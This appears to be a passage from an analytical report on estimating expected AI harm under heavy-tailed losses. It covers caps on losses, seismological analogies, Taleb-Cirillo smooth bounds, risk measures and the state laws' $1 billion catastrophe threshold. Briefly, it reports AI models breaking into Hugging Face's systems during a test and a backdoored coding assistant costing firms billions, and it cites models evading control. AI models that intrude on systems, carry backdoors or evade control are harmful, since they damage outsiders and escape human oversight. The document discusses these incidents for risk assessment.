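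Large companies may be able to absorb such a loss or pass it on to their customers. CSIS concludes that much of the rest falls on smaller businesses and consumers, who usually have neither insurance for it nor a contract with the developer. Other victims may have no connection with the product. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the damage. Governments have agreed to bear part of the largest losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism, and CSIS proposes something similar for AI, which would move some of the harm to taxpayers.

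In this example, an estimate of harm to the public would count 10% of the loss if it included only insurance payments and developers' liabilities.

### How seismologists constrain the largest earthquake

Seismologists also have a heavy tail and a short record, but they can use a physical constraint that is independent of past earthquakes. They measure an earthquake's size by its seismic moment, which is the area of the fault that slips multiplied by the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. One extra unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times the moment. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra, 2019) explains that moments follow a power law with a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7. A power law with an index that low has an infinite mean, which is physically impossible for seismic moment, so the power law must fail for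 the largest earthquakes.

The corner magnitude is roughly where the power law fails and larger earthquakes become much rarer. Corral and Serra found that, in one common model, a worldwide record of 7,585 earthquakes was compatible with corner magnitudes from 8.6 to 10.2. The seismic moment at magnitude 10.2 is about 250 times the moment at 8.6. With a tail index of 2/3, raising the corner magnitude from 8.6 to 10.2 makes the mean moment about six times as large.

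The extra constraint comes from the slow movement of the Earth's plates. Where two plates stick together, their movement strains the rock until an earthquake releases the strain. Over a long enough period, earthquakes must release moment as fast as it accumulates. Seismologists calculate the rate of accumulation from the length and width of the fault, the stiffness of the rock, the speed of the plates and the share of the movement that earthquakes account for. If N earthquakes a year exceed a threshold M₀, the tail index is β and the largest possible moment is H, then

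N × M₀ × β/(1−β) × (H/M₀)^(1−β) = rate of accumulation.

The left-hand side is the formula for expected harm under a high cap, with seismic moment in place of dollars. An analyst of AI harm assumes H and calculates the annual total, whereas seismologists know the annual total from the movement of the plates and can solve for H.

Kagan and Jackson (2011) used this method in *Tohoku earthquake* to estimate a corner magnitude of 9.0 to 9.7 for zones where one plate slides beneath another. Japan's official hazard map had put the maximum for the Tohoku area at about 7.7. The March 2011 earthquake there had a magnitude of 9.1. The earthquake and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 20,000 people.

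The Tohoku record also shows how unstable an estimate from past events can be. In *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), Kagan and Jackson estimated the area's corner magnitude from recorded earthquakes alone. Their estimate was 7.8 using data from before the Tohoku earthquake and 10.97 once they included that earthquake. The estimate from plate movement was 9.3 in both cases.

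The method is stable but imprecise. A factor-of-two error in the fault's width changes the corner magnitude by about 0.6, or a factor of eight in moment. Earlier estimates by the same method were only 8.5 to 8.7, mainly because they used different values for such inputs. The constraint also fixes only an average, so it doesn't prove that a strict maximum exists. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* starts from the requirement that the rate of release is finite and derives a tail that fades out gradually.

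### Whether AI harm has a comparable constraint

A similar constraint for AI would be very useful. In the running example, knowing that harm averages $360 million a year in the long run would imply a cap of $100 billion. The cap would then be unnecessary for estimating expected harm, because the long-run average is the expected harm. It would still help in estimating the variance or the chance of a particular disaster, but only roughly, because the implied cap is very sensitive to the average. If the true average were $720 million, the implied cap would be about $2.5 trillion, or 25 times as high.

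AI harm seems to have no equivalent of plate movement, because it doesn't build up at a measurable rate until an incident releases it. An analyst could use an outside estimate of annual losses, such as the $500 billion for cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues used, but that figure describes recent years, so it probably leaves out the worst attacks if they happen once a century. Plate movement is informative because it reflects the strain that will cause earthquakes nobody has yet recorded.

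The number of systems that share a model offers a weaker constraint. If 50,000 firms rely on one model and a fault in it could cost each of them at most $2 million, a single failure can't cost those firms more than $100 billion. This limits only one kind of incident, whereas the seismologists can solve an equation for the cap. The limit could still be useful when the inputs are poor. If the $100 billion might be ten times too high or too low, the mean in the running example lies between about $21 million and $59 million, a much narrower range than the $12 million to $155 million from the example's original three caps.

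The main difficulty is estimating the loss per firm. Gen Re could take it from a contract, but a firm's actual loss can exceed $2 million, and the loss may spread to people who don't use the model. The number of users can also grow quickly, so the cap needs regular updating. Leung and colleagues single out dependence on a few widely used models as the clearest new problem for insurers. Counting users is a sensible way to bound that risk, but it doesn't bound the harm from deliberate attacks on outsiders or from a loss of control over an AI system, because the victims needn't be users.

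### Putting a prior on the cap

When several caps remain plausible, the analyst can give each a probability and average the results. These probabilities form a prior, a statement of belief before looking at the loss record. With equal weights on the three caps in the running example, the mean is

(12 + 36 + 155) / 3 = about $68 million,

so expected harm is about $680 million a year. The $100 trillion cap accounts for 76% of that. It also accounts for more than 99.9% of the second moment, so the other two caps hardly affect the variance.

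Averaging lets readers see how much each cap contributes and question its weight, but the result still depends on the caps, and now also on the weights. If the highest cap gets a weight of 10% and the others 45% each, the mean falls to $37 million. If the highest cap gets 1% and the others split the rest equally, the mean is $25 million. The $68 million figure assumes a one-in-three chance that a $100 trillion loss is possible, and an analyst who reported only that figure would hide this judgement.

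Loss data change these weights very slowly. If the tail index is known to be 0.8, a ten-year record of 100 incidents, none above $1 billion, is about 1.5 times as probable under the $1 billion cap as under either higher cap. Updating from equal weights raises the weight on the $1 billion cap to 43% and leaves about 29% on each of the others, so the mean falls only from $68 million to $60 million. A single loss above $1 billion would instead have ruled out the $1 billion cap and raised the mean to about $95 million.

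Seismologists have better grounds for their priors than analysts of AI harm do. *Consideration of prior information in the inference* (2018) calls prior information a very popular way to estimate the largest possible magnitude. For nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* takes its priors from groups of regions with similar crust, then assigns weights to this method and an alternative. AI has no obvious equivalent to a group of similar regions. An analyst could collect the worst losses from other technologies, but each is only a lower bound on the loss that technology could cause.

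### When a wide prior brings the infinite mean back

A seemingly reasonable prior that allows for uncertainty about the cap can make the estimate infinite again. The simplest example is a prior that gives some probability to there being no cap. If α is 1 or less, the uncapped mean is infinite, so any average that includes it is also infinite, even if its weight is one in a million.

The same can happen when every possible cap is finite. Suppose that α is below 1, so that the mean grows roughly as H^(1−α), and that the probability of the true cap exceeding H falls as H^(−γ). The average over the prior is then finite only when

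γ > 1 − α.

In the running example, the mean is finite only if γ is greater than 0.2, so the probability that the cap exceeds H must fall by more than 37% each time H rises tenfold. Suppose the lowest possible cap is $1 billion. The mean is about $43 million if the probability halves with each tenfold rise, about $158 million if it falls by 40%, and infinite if it falls by a third. Hardly anyone could say which of these three rates best describes their beliefs about AI.

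Counting future generations raises the same problem. The expected number of future births was 100 million divided by the annual background risk of extinction. If that risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 in 1,000, the average number of births is infinite, because risks very close to zero imply enormous numbers of births.

Ending the prior at a highest conceivable cap always makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on that endpoint. If the prior gives equal probability to each tenfold band of caps between $1 billion and $100 trillion, the mean is about $58 million. Extending the prior to $100,000 trillion raises the mean to about $164 million.

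## Ways of imposing a cap: truncation, capping and smooth bounds

After choosing H, an analyst still has to decide what to do with the probability that the fitted tail puts above it. In the running example with a $100 billion cap, one incident in 10,000 exceeds the cap under the uncapped Pareto, which is one every 1,000 years at 10 incidents a year. The mean ranges from $36.0 million to $46.0 million, depending on which of four common rules the analyst uses.

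### Four rules for the same H

Truncation removes losses above the cap H and spreads their probability over the smaller losses. This describes a loss that physically cannot exceed H, such as flood damage in a region with a known stock of buildings.

Capping keeps the incident and counts it as exactly $100 billion, which suits an insurer or a company whose payments stop at a limit.

Tempering lets the power law fade out gradually. The exceedance probability is multiplied by an exponential factor:

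P(X > x) = (L/x)^α × e^(−(x−L)/H), for x ≥ L.

With tempering, H is the scale at which the tail begins to fade strongly, and losses above H remain possible. The corner magnitude in seismology plays the same role. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* suggests that the tail may fade in insurance because insurers may inspect the largest claims more closely and so pay less on them than the pattern of mid-sized claims suggests. Tempering might also describe AI incidents that become harder to sustain as they grow because more people try to stop them.

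The fourth rule is the smooth bound that Taleb and Cirillo propose for quantities with a remote but certain maximum. The analyst stretches the range between L and H into one with no upper limit, fits an ordinary heavy tail, and then compresses the fitted tail back below H. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) sets a bank's maximum loss at its entire value.

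The table applies each rule to the running example, with α = 0.8 and H = $100 billion throughout.

| Rule | Mean severity | Expected harm per year | Standard deviation of severity | Chance of a loss above $90 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | $36.0 million | $360 million | $0.82 billion | 1 in 114,000 |
| Smooth bound | $41.9 million | $419 million | $1.09 billion | 1 in 19,500 |
| Tempering | $41.9 million | $419 million | $1.35 billion | 1 in 22,600 |
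| Capping | $46.0 million | $460 million | $1.29 billion | 1 in 9,200 |

Capping gives a mean 28% higher than truncation does. The difference, $10 million, is the probability of an incident reaching the cap (1 in 10,000) multiplied by the cap ($100 billion). Moving the cap from $1 billion to $100 trillion multiplied the truncated mean by thirteen, so an analyst with limited time should spend most of it on choosing the cap, H. How the cap is imposed matters more for the standard deviation, which is 66% higher under tempering than under truncation.

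The choice between truncation and capping matters more when the tail is heavier. With α = 0.6, at the lower end of the range for cyber losses, truncation gives a mean of $149 million and capping gives $249 million.

### The smooth bound step by step

Call the bounded loss Y. Taleb and Cirillo transform it into an unbounded variable Z:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)].

A loss equal to L stays at L, and Z goes to infinity as Y approaches H. The transformation barely changes losses far below H. With the $100 billion cap, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion and $10 billion becomes $10.5 billion. But $50 billion becomes $69 billion, $90 billion becomes $230 billion and $99 billion becomes $461 billion.

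The analyst then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed losses above a threshold. Taking L as that threshold, the fitted tail is

P(Z > z) = [1 + (z − L)/(ασ)]^(−α),

where σ is the scale and α is one divided by the fitted shape ξ. Since Z has no upper limit, a fitted α below 1 is no longer a contradiction. The mean of Z is infinite, but the mean of Y isn't. To get back to Y, the analyst reverses the transformation:

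Y = H − (H − L) × e^(−(Z−L)/H).

The mean of Y is L plus the area under its survival function above L. Measured along Z, each extra dollar adds only (1 − L/H) × e^(−(z−L)/H) dollars to Y, so

E[Y] = L + (1 − L/H) × ∫ [1 + (z−L)/(ασ)]^(−α) × e^(−(z−L)/H) dz,

with the integral running from L to infinity. The exponential makes this finite for any α. Substituting t = (ασ + z − L)/H turns the integral into a standard function and gives the shadow mean:

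E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1−α, k), with k = ασ/H.

Γ(s, k) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1) e^(−t) from k to infinity. Taleb and Cirillo call the result a shadow mean because it isn't immediately visible in the data.

In the running example, the generalised Pareto is identical to the simple Pareto when σ = L/α = $1.25 million. Then k is 1/100,000, k^0.8 is 1/10,000 and Γ(0.2, k) is 4.091, so the mean in millions of dollars is 1 + 99,999 × 0.0001 × 4.091, or 41.9. Tempering gives the same answer because its mean contains the same integral without the factor 1 − L/H, which is almost exactly 1 here.

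Spreadsheets usually offer only the lower part of the gamma function, as a share of the whole. Here that share is 10.9% of Γ(0.2) = 4.591, and subtracting it leaves 4.091. When α is between 1 and 2, the first argument is negative, and most software needs the identity

Γ(1−α, k) = [Γ(2−α, k) − k^(1−α) e^(−k)] / (1−α).

Taleb (2020) reprints the formula unchanged in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, and the two applications below use it in equivalent notation. Two details could mislead someone copying it. The original paper's density of Z has z where it should have z − L, although the lines that follow are correct. The book's chapter on wars uses σ for the product written ασ here, so entering this section's σ ($1.25 million) there instead of ασ ($1 million) would raise the running example's mean from $41.9 million to $49.6 million.

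### Does truncation give a higher mean?

In the running example, Taleb and Cirillo's smooth bound gives a mean 16% higher than truncation with the same α and H. This contradicts their claim that truncation gives the higher expectation, particularly when α is below 1.

The likely explanation is that the paper mislabels a ratio. It supports its claim with a formula that it describes as the smooth mean divided by the truncated mean, but the algebra shows that the formula is the truncated mean divided by the smooth mean. At α = 0.8, with a cap 100,000 times the scale, this ratio is about 0.86. Taleb's book repeats both the claim and the formula.

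The next table gives mean severity in millions of dollars with a $1 million threshold and a $100 billion cap.

| Tail index α | Truncation | Smooth bound | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 149 | 220 | 249 |
| 0.8 | 36.0 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 5.40 | 5.42 | 5.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.991 | 2.989 | 2.994 |

For a high cap and α below 1, the truncated mean divided by the smooth mean is roughly α/Γ(2−α), where Γ here is the ordinary gamma function. This ratio is 0.87 at α = 0.8 and 0.56 at α = 0.5. Truncation gives the higher mean once α passes about 1.3, but the difference is then negligible.

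The comparisons above use the same α under each rule. An analyst who fits α separately may get a different order, and the paper points out that truncation requires a new fit. For Clark's earthquake record, which comes close to its estimated cap, refitting α for truncation raised the truncated mean from 69,000 deaths to 89,000. The smooth bound gives 80,000 with the α fitted without a cap. The claim seems to hold only when truncation with a refitted α is compared with a smooth bound that keeps the original α.

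That comparison is unfair because the smooth bound needs its own fit. Stretching the largest losses makes the tail of Z heavier than the tail of Y. In a long record generated by Clark's capped model, a Pareto fitted to the transformed losses would have an index of about 0.81, and the smooth mean would be about 90,000, so the two rules would give nearly the same mean.

Refitting can't close the 16% gap when the losses are far below H. In the running example, the largest loss in a typical record of 100 incidents is $316 million, and the transformation raises it by about $0.5 million. Every rule therefore gives practically the same estimate of α.

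### Deaths in war

The largest application is to war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It scales each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 5% of humanity counts as 360 million deaths. It sets the upper bound, H, at the same 7.2 billion.

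Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, the estimated shape ξ is 1.59, so α is 0.63 and an uncapped mean would be infinite. The shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths per conflict, 2.1 times the sample mean of 17.7 million for the same conflicts. This ratio varies between 1.85 and 2.88 across thresholds from 50,000 to 1 million.

Raising H by a quarter, to 9 billion, increases the shadow mean by only 9.5%, to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb argue that their conclusions hold for any H between 6 and 9 billion, and they are right. But that range is narrow because everyone agrees on the size of the population, and nobody has such a figure for the largest possible AI incident in dollars.

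The exact ratio is less certain. Putting the paper's fitted α and σ into its own formula gives a shadow mean of about 30.5 million, not 36.9 million, and a ratio of 1.7. This still supports the conclusion that the sample mean is too low, but the difference between the two shadow means is larger than the effect of changing H to 9 billion.

With the printed values, about 63% of the shadow mean also comes from wars deadlier, relative to population, than any in the record. The deadliest recorded, the Three Kingdoms wars in China, killed about 19% of humanity. The paper's statistical checks don't test the curve above that level. Cirillo and Taleb drew 100,000 resampled versions of the record and found ξ at or below 1 in fewer than 0.5% of them. This is good evidence that the recorded tail is heavy, but resampling past wars can't show how the curve behaves between 19% and 100% of humanity.

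How historians define a war affects the estimates more than H does. Taleb's book splits conflicts longer than 25 years into shorter ones, and reports an α of 0.53 and shadow means 3.3 to 3.8 times the sample means. At a threshold of 100,000 scaled deaths, the ratio is 3.5, compared with 2.4 in the earlier paper.

### Deaths in pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They set H to 7.7 billion. Their main results use recorded death tolls, not scaled to today's population. About 35% of the epidemics exceed the threshold of 200,000 deaths. The fitted ξ is 1.62, so α is 0.62.

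The reported shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold is 20.1 million deaths, about 1.4 times the sample mean of 13.9 million. Combining it with the smaller epidemics gives an overall mean of 7 million, compared with a recorded mean of 4.9 million.

This calculation appears to contain an error that understates the risk. The fitted scale above the threshold is 1.17 million deaths, which gives a shadow mean of about 57 million. A shadow mean of 20.1 million requires a scale of about 211,000. The paper derives that smaller scale to describe all 72 epidemics, so it shouldn't be used to calculate the mean for the largest 35%. With the larger scale, the shadow mean is about four times the sample mean, and the overall mean is roughly 20 million.

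H again matters less than the tail index. Setting H to today's population of about 8.3 billion would raise the shadow mean by 3%, and doubling H would raise it by 31%. But the standard error of ξ is 0.52. With the scale fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error gives a mean of 14 million, and raising it by one standard error gives 147 million.

Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could bring ξ below 1, but they prefer to treat the unbounded mean as infinite. They also made 10,000 copies of the data, randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1 in all of them. Such tests address the poor quality of historical records, but not the much larger uncertainty from having only about 25 epidemics in the tail.

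### What happens close to the bound

Taleb and Cirillo object to truncation because it creates a "cliff", with some density just below H and none above it. Their transformation is meant to avoid this. The exceedance probability does fall continuously to zero, but the density falls only until losses reach a fraction 1 − e^(−(1+α)) of H, and then rises without limit as losses approach H.

In the running example, the smooth bound's probability density is lowest at about $83 billion. Losses between $99 billion and $100 billion have a probability of about 1 in 34,000, slightly more than all losses between $50 billion and $60 billion. The smooth bound therefore resembles capping, except that the probability capping places at H is spread over a short distance below it. This is why its mean lies between those of capping and truncation.

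For wars with α = 0.63, the same property implies that a war that kills more than 90% of humanity has about a 65% chance of killing more than 99%, which is a strong claim. The figure comes entirely from the choice of a logarithm in the transformation, and another smooth function with the same H would give a different figure. Somebody might still defend it by arguing that a society reduced to a tenth of its size would collapse.

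The logarithm makes standard tail-fitting methods available and doesn't depend on the parameters being estimated. Those are good practical reasons to use it, and no alternative has better evidence near H, where there are no observations. An analyst can still check how much the choice matters by recomputing the mean with truncation and capping. If a decision depends on whether the mean is $36 million or $46 million, the evidence for it is too weak whichever rule the analyst uses.

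### Whether the power law reaches the bound

All four rules assume that the power law continues nearly to H. If the tail steepens much earlier, they all overstate the mean. If the index in the running example rises from 0.8 to 2 for losses above $1 billion, the mean is about $20 million under every rule, and raising the cap above $100 billion hardly changes it.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits Pareto tails to annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, measured as a share of world population. It repeats the fit on fewer and fewer of the worst years and finds that the tail becomes much steeper above about 0.1% of humanity killed a year. A fit that starts near that level implies an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000, while a fit to the worst 32 years implies about 1 in 100 billion.

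The steepening at 0.1% of the population can't be explained by the fact that deaths can't exceed the population, as the post suggests. For an index of 0.6 or more, truncation or a smooth bound at the full population would bend the tail there by less than 2%, which is far too little to see on a chart.

The data may explain the steepening better. Each observation is a year, so one long war accounts for many of the worst observations, and a war that kills 2% of humanity over 20 years never appears as a 2% event. The worst years in the analysis fall in the first half of the 17th century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War. They rank so high only because an adjustment for missing records multiplies deaths in that period by about twelve. Peter Brecke, who compiled the conflict data and suggested the adjustment, called it little better than a wild guess. Without the adjustment, the worst years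 are those of the two world wars. The steepening may be real, but 32 years from a handful of wars are weak evidence for a risk as low as 1 in 100 billion.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) questions whether the tail of the distribution for pandemics is a power law. Corral fits a lognormal distribution to the same 72 epidemics and simulates data from it. The simulated data pass the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb used as evidence of a power law. His estimate of α also keeps rising with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. A power law describes the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the lognormal fits significantly better once he includes epidemics with fewer than about 350,000 deaths.

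Corral's lognormal has a finite mean, but the mean still depends on the cap. With his fitted values, the uncapped mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and 56% of it comes from epidemics that would kill more than 7.7 billion people. Truncating the lognormal at 7.7 billion lowers the mean to about 11 million, and capping it there lowers it to about 14 million. In his section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo describes the moments of war deaths as finite "even if difficult to estimate", and the mean of this lognormal is at least as hard to estimate.

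## Measures of risk that depend less on the cap

An analyst who can't defend a particular cap can report a measure that changes less than the mean when the cap moves. Insurers, banks and statisticians use several such measures, but most of them are less sensitive to the cap because they leave out some of the harm from the largest incidents.

### Exceedance probabilities

In the running example, the chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion is 0.388% with truncation at $100 billion and 0.398% with truncation at $100 trillion. The two chances differ by about 2.5%, while the mean cost more than quadruples, from $36.0 million to $155 million. At 10 incidents a year, a loss above $1 billion happens about once every 25 years under either cap.

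For a truncated Pareto, the chance of exceeding an amount x between L and H is

P(X > x) = [(L/x)^α − (L/H)^α] / [1 − (L/H)^α].

If H is far above L, truncation lowers the chance that harm exceeds x by a fraction of about (x/H)^α. With α = 0.8, the reduction is 2.5% when the cap is 100 times x, 16% when it is ten times x and 57% when it is twice x. The analyst should therefore choose an x well below every plausible cap. With capping instead of truncation, the chance doesn't depend on the cap when x is below H.

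Counting the losses above $1 billion gives a standard error of 10% after about 25,000 incidents, whichever of the two caps is right. Estimating the mean that precisely took 51,000 incidents under the lower cap and 11 million under the higher one. No record of AI incidents has even 25,000 comparable losses, so in practice the analyst has to fit a curve. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, do this for European floods, storms and extreme temperatures with a generalised Pareto tail above a high threshold t:

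P(X > x) ≈ P(X > t) × [1 + ξ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The first factor, the share of losses above t, comes from the record, and the second comes from the fitted tail. In the running example, 15.8% of incidents exceed $10 million and 2.5% of those exceed $1 billion, so 0.398% of all incidents exceed $1 billion if there is no cap.

The tail index still matters as much as it did for the mean. A record of 100 incidents left α between about 0.64 and 0.96. Under the $100 billion cap, the expected frequency of losses above $1 billion ranges from once in 9 years to once in 77 years across those values. Pacifici and colleagues allow for such uncertainty by averaging over the parameter values that fit the data. An averaged exceedance probability stays finite because it can't be larger than 1, even where averaging would make the mean infinite. With equal weights on 0.64, 0.80 and 0.96 and no cap, the chance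 that an incident causes a loss above $1 billion is 0.58%.

### The $1 billion line in two state laws

An exceedance probability is also the closest match to two US states' definitions of catastrophic risk from AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define it in nearly identical terms, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.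 According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an amendment brought some of its key definitions into line with California's.

Because the definitions have no upper limit, a developer can estimate the chance of a loss above $1 billion without choosing between a cap of $100 billion and one of $100 trillion. But neither definition includes a probability. If the running example described one developer's models, the developer would expect a loss above $1 billion about once in 25 years, and would still have to judge whether that risk was "material".

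Where to set the threshold is a political choice. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of the Californian bill that covered only incidents with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. If casualties followed a power law with an index of 0.8, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 would make qualifying incidents about 74% more frequent.

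An estimate of total harm needs adjusting before it can be compared with the legal threshold. The dollar threshold covers only property, and New York's law excludes falls in the value of shares. The threshold also applies to a single incident, while estimates of expected harm usually cover a year. Anterola and colleagues note this mismatch when they use the Californian threshold. Eight million successful phishing attacks a year at $10,000 each cost $80 billion, yet no single attack comes near $1 billion. An attack that costs $100 billion once in 1,000 years adds only $100 million a year to expected harm, but could easily meet the legal definition.

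Neither law's definitions settle where one incident ends and another begins. In the Gen Re case described earlier, a hidden backdoor in a coding assistant cost 4,000 firms $3 million each. That is $12 billion if counted as one incident, but if each firm's loss is a separate incident, none reaches 1% of the legal threshold. The earlier Californian draft also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to defend counting the losses as one incident.

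The main weakness of an exceedance probability is that it treats a loss of $1.1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion as the same event. Reporting it for several thresholds helps. With no cap, the running example has a loss above $1 billion every 25 years on average, above $10 billion every 158 years and above $100 billion every 1,000 years. A reader who doubts that a $100 billion loss is possible can disregard the last figure and still use the first two.

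### Quantiles and expected shortfall

To find a quantile, the analyst chooses a probability and calculates the corresponding loss. The 99% quantile is the loss that one incident in 100 exceeds. Banks call this measure Value-at-Risk. Expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average of the worst 1% of losses. The next table shows both measures for the running example, with truncation.

| Cap H | 99% quantile | Expected shortfall at 99% | Mean |
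|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $209 million | $430 million | $12.0 million |
| $100 billion | $312 million | $2.7 billion | $36.0 million |
| $100 trillion | $316 million | $14.7 billion | $155 million |

Raising the cap from $100 billion to $100 trillion increases the quantile by about 1% but makes expected shortfall more than five times as large. Expected shortfall grows by a larger factor than the mean because the mean equals 1% of expected shortfall plus the contribution of the other 99% of incidents, which is about $8.6 million under both caps.

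Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) give a more general account of the difference in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They studied the whole procedure that leads from a loss record to a reported figure. Roughly, they call a procedure robust if a small change in the distribution that generates the losses causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. They found that quantiles estimated directly from the record are robust, but expected shortfall estimated the same way is not.

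For example, in a record of 1,000 incidents, the 99% quantile is roughly the tenth-largest loss, while expected shortfall is the average of the ten largest. In the running example without a cap, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically about $5.6 billion. If that loss were $56 billion instead, expected shortfall would rise by about $5 billion and the quantile would stay the same.

The result depends on what counts as a small change. *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016) explains that the 2010 result uses the Lévy metric, under which two distributions are close if their exceedance probabilities are close, apart from small shifts in the losses. The models with the $100 billion and $100 trillion caps are almost identical under this metric, because their exceedance probabilities never differ by more than about 1 in 10,000. A robust measure should give nearly the same value for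 both, as the quantile does.

The mean and expected shortfall also count as robust under a different measure of closeness. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports that both are continuous with respect to the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which losses would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. This doesn't make them less sensitive to the cap, because the Wasserstein distance between the two models is $119 million, equal to the difference between their means, so the models are no longer close by this measure.

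Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give a simple way to see how sensitive a measure is. Mix the original distribution with a tiny probability ε of a fixed loss κ. The new mean is

(1 − ε) × old mean + ε × κ,

which has no limit as κ grows, however small ε is. Suppose the analyst uses the $100 billion cap but adds a one-in-a-million chance per incident of a $100 trillion loss. The mean rises from $36 million to $136 million, and expected shortfall rises from $2.7 billion to $12.7 billion. The 99% quantile rises by about $40,000. Shapiro and Li prove that a large family of measures, including expected shortfall, has the same weakness as the mean.

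That family consists of the coherent risk measures, which among other things never rate a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts. Cont and colleagues found that this property conflicts with robustness. Quantiles are robust but lack it. Under the $100 billion cap, the 99% quantiles of two independent losses add up to $625 million, but the 99% quantile of their total is at least $730 million. An insurer that added up the quantiles of its separate policies could therefore hold too little capital.

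A robust measure can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a proposed safeguard halves the cost of every ordinary incident in the running example but fails completely in one incident out of 1,000, at a cost of $1 trillion. The 99% quantile falls from $312 million to about $178 million, which makes the safeguard look like a large improvement, but the mean rises from $36 million to about $1 billion. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) shows that in many simple problems, minimizing Value-at-Risk generally gives a solution that isn't robust, while minimizing expected shortfall generally gives one that is. A developer with a quantile target could likewise meet it by moving harm into the part of the tail beyond the quantile.

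The division into robust and non-robust measures may also be too sharp. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) proposes an index of robustness that runs from zero to infinity, with analysts giving up some robustness to gain sensitivity to the tail. Cont, Deguest and He (2011), in *Loss-based risk measures*, suggest that the choice should depend on the use. A clearing house that frequently recalculates its customers' deposits may need a figure that doesn't jump, while an investor dividing money among assets may care more about how risks combine.

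Chen and Wang advise analysts who can't rule out an infinite mean to consider methods based on the ranking of losses instead of averages, which favours quantiles. This is good advice for describing recorded losses, but expected harm is an average, so a quantile can't replace it in a calculation that needs the total.

Cont and colleagues also found that the sensitivity of expected shortfall depends on how the analyst estimates it. For example, fitting a normal distribution makes the estimate much less sensitive to one extra loss than calculating it directly from the recorded losses. For AI incidents, this stability would be misleading because it comes from the normal distribution's thin tail, which assigns almost no probability to the extreme losses in dispute.

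### Layers

An analyst who does need the total can at least separate the part that depends on the cap from the part that doesn't. Insurers do this by dividing each loss into layers. A loss of $4 billion puts $1 billion in the layer up to $1 billion, $3 billion in the layer from $1 billion to $10 billion, and nothing higher up. The expected loss in a layer from a to b is the area under the survival function between those amounts. For an uncapped Pareto with α other than 1 and a at or above L, it is

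L^α × (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

The table applies this to the running example. It uses an uncapped tail, so a reader can impose any of the listed upper limits as a cap by adding up the layers below that limit.

| Layer of each loss | Expected loss per incident | Expected loss per year | How often an incident reaches the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion | $15.9 million | $159 million | every incident |
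| $1 billion to $10 billion | $11.6 million | $116 million | every 25 years |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $18.5 million | $185 million | every 158 years |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $29.2 million | $292 million | every 1,000 years |

The first three layers add up to $46.0 million, the mean when losses are capped at $100 billion. Adding the fourth gives $75.2 million, the mean when losses are capped at $1 trillion. Two people who disagree about whether a $1 trillion incident is possible can therefore agree on the first three layers and disagree only about the fourth.

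Layers above $1 billion follow the same pattern as the tenfold bands described earlier. Each is ten times as wide as the one below, but with α = 0.8 an incident is only 6.3 times less likely to reach it, so its expected loss is 1.58 times as large. At α = 1.2, each layer would add 37% less than the one below. The bottom layer in the table has a larger expected loss than the second only because it covers everything from zero to $1 billion. The part between $100 million and $1 billion contributes $7.3 million.

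Truncation complicates this slightly because deleting the largest losses rescales the probabilities of the rest. Truncating at $100 billion shrinks the bottom layer by less than 1%, to $15.8 million, and the layer from $10 billion to $100 billion by about half, to $9.5 million. Most of the difference between the two ways of imposing a cap is therefore in the layer just below the cap.

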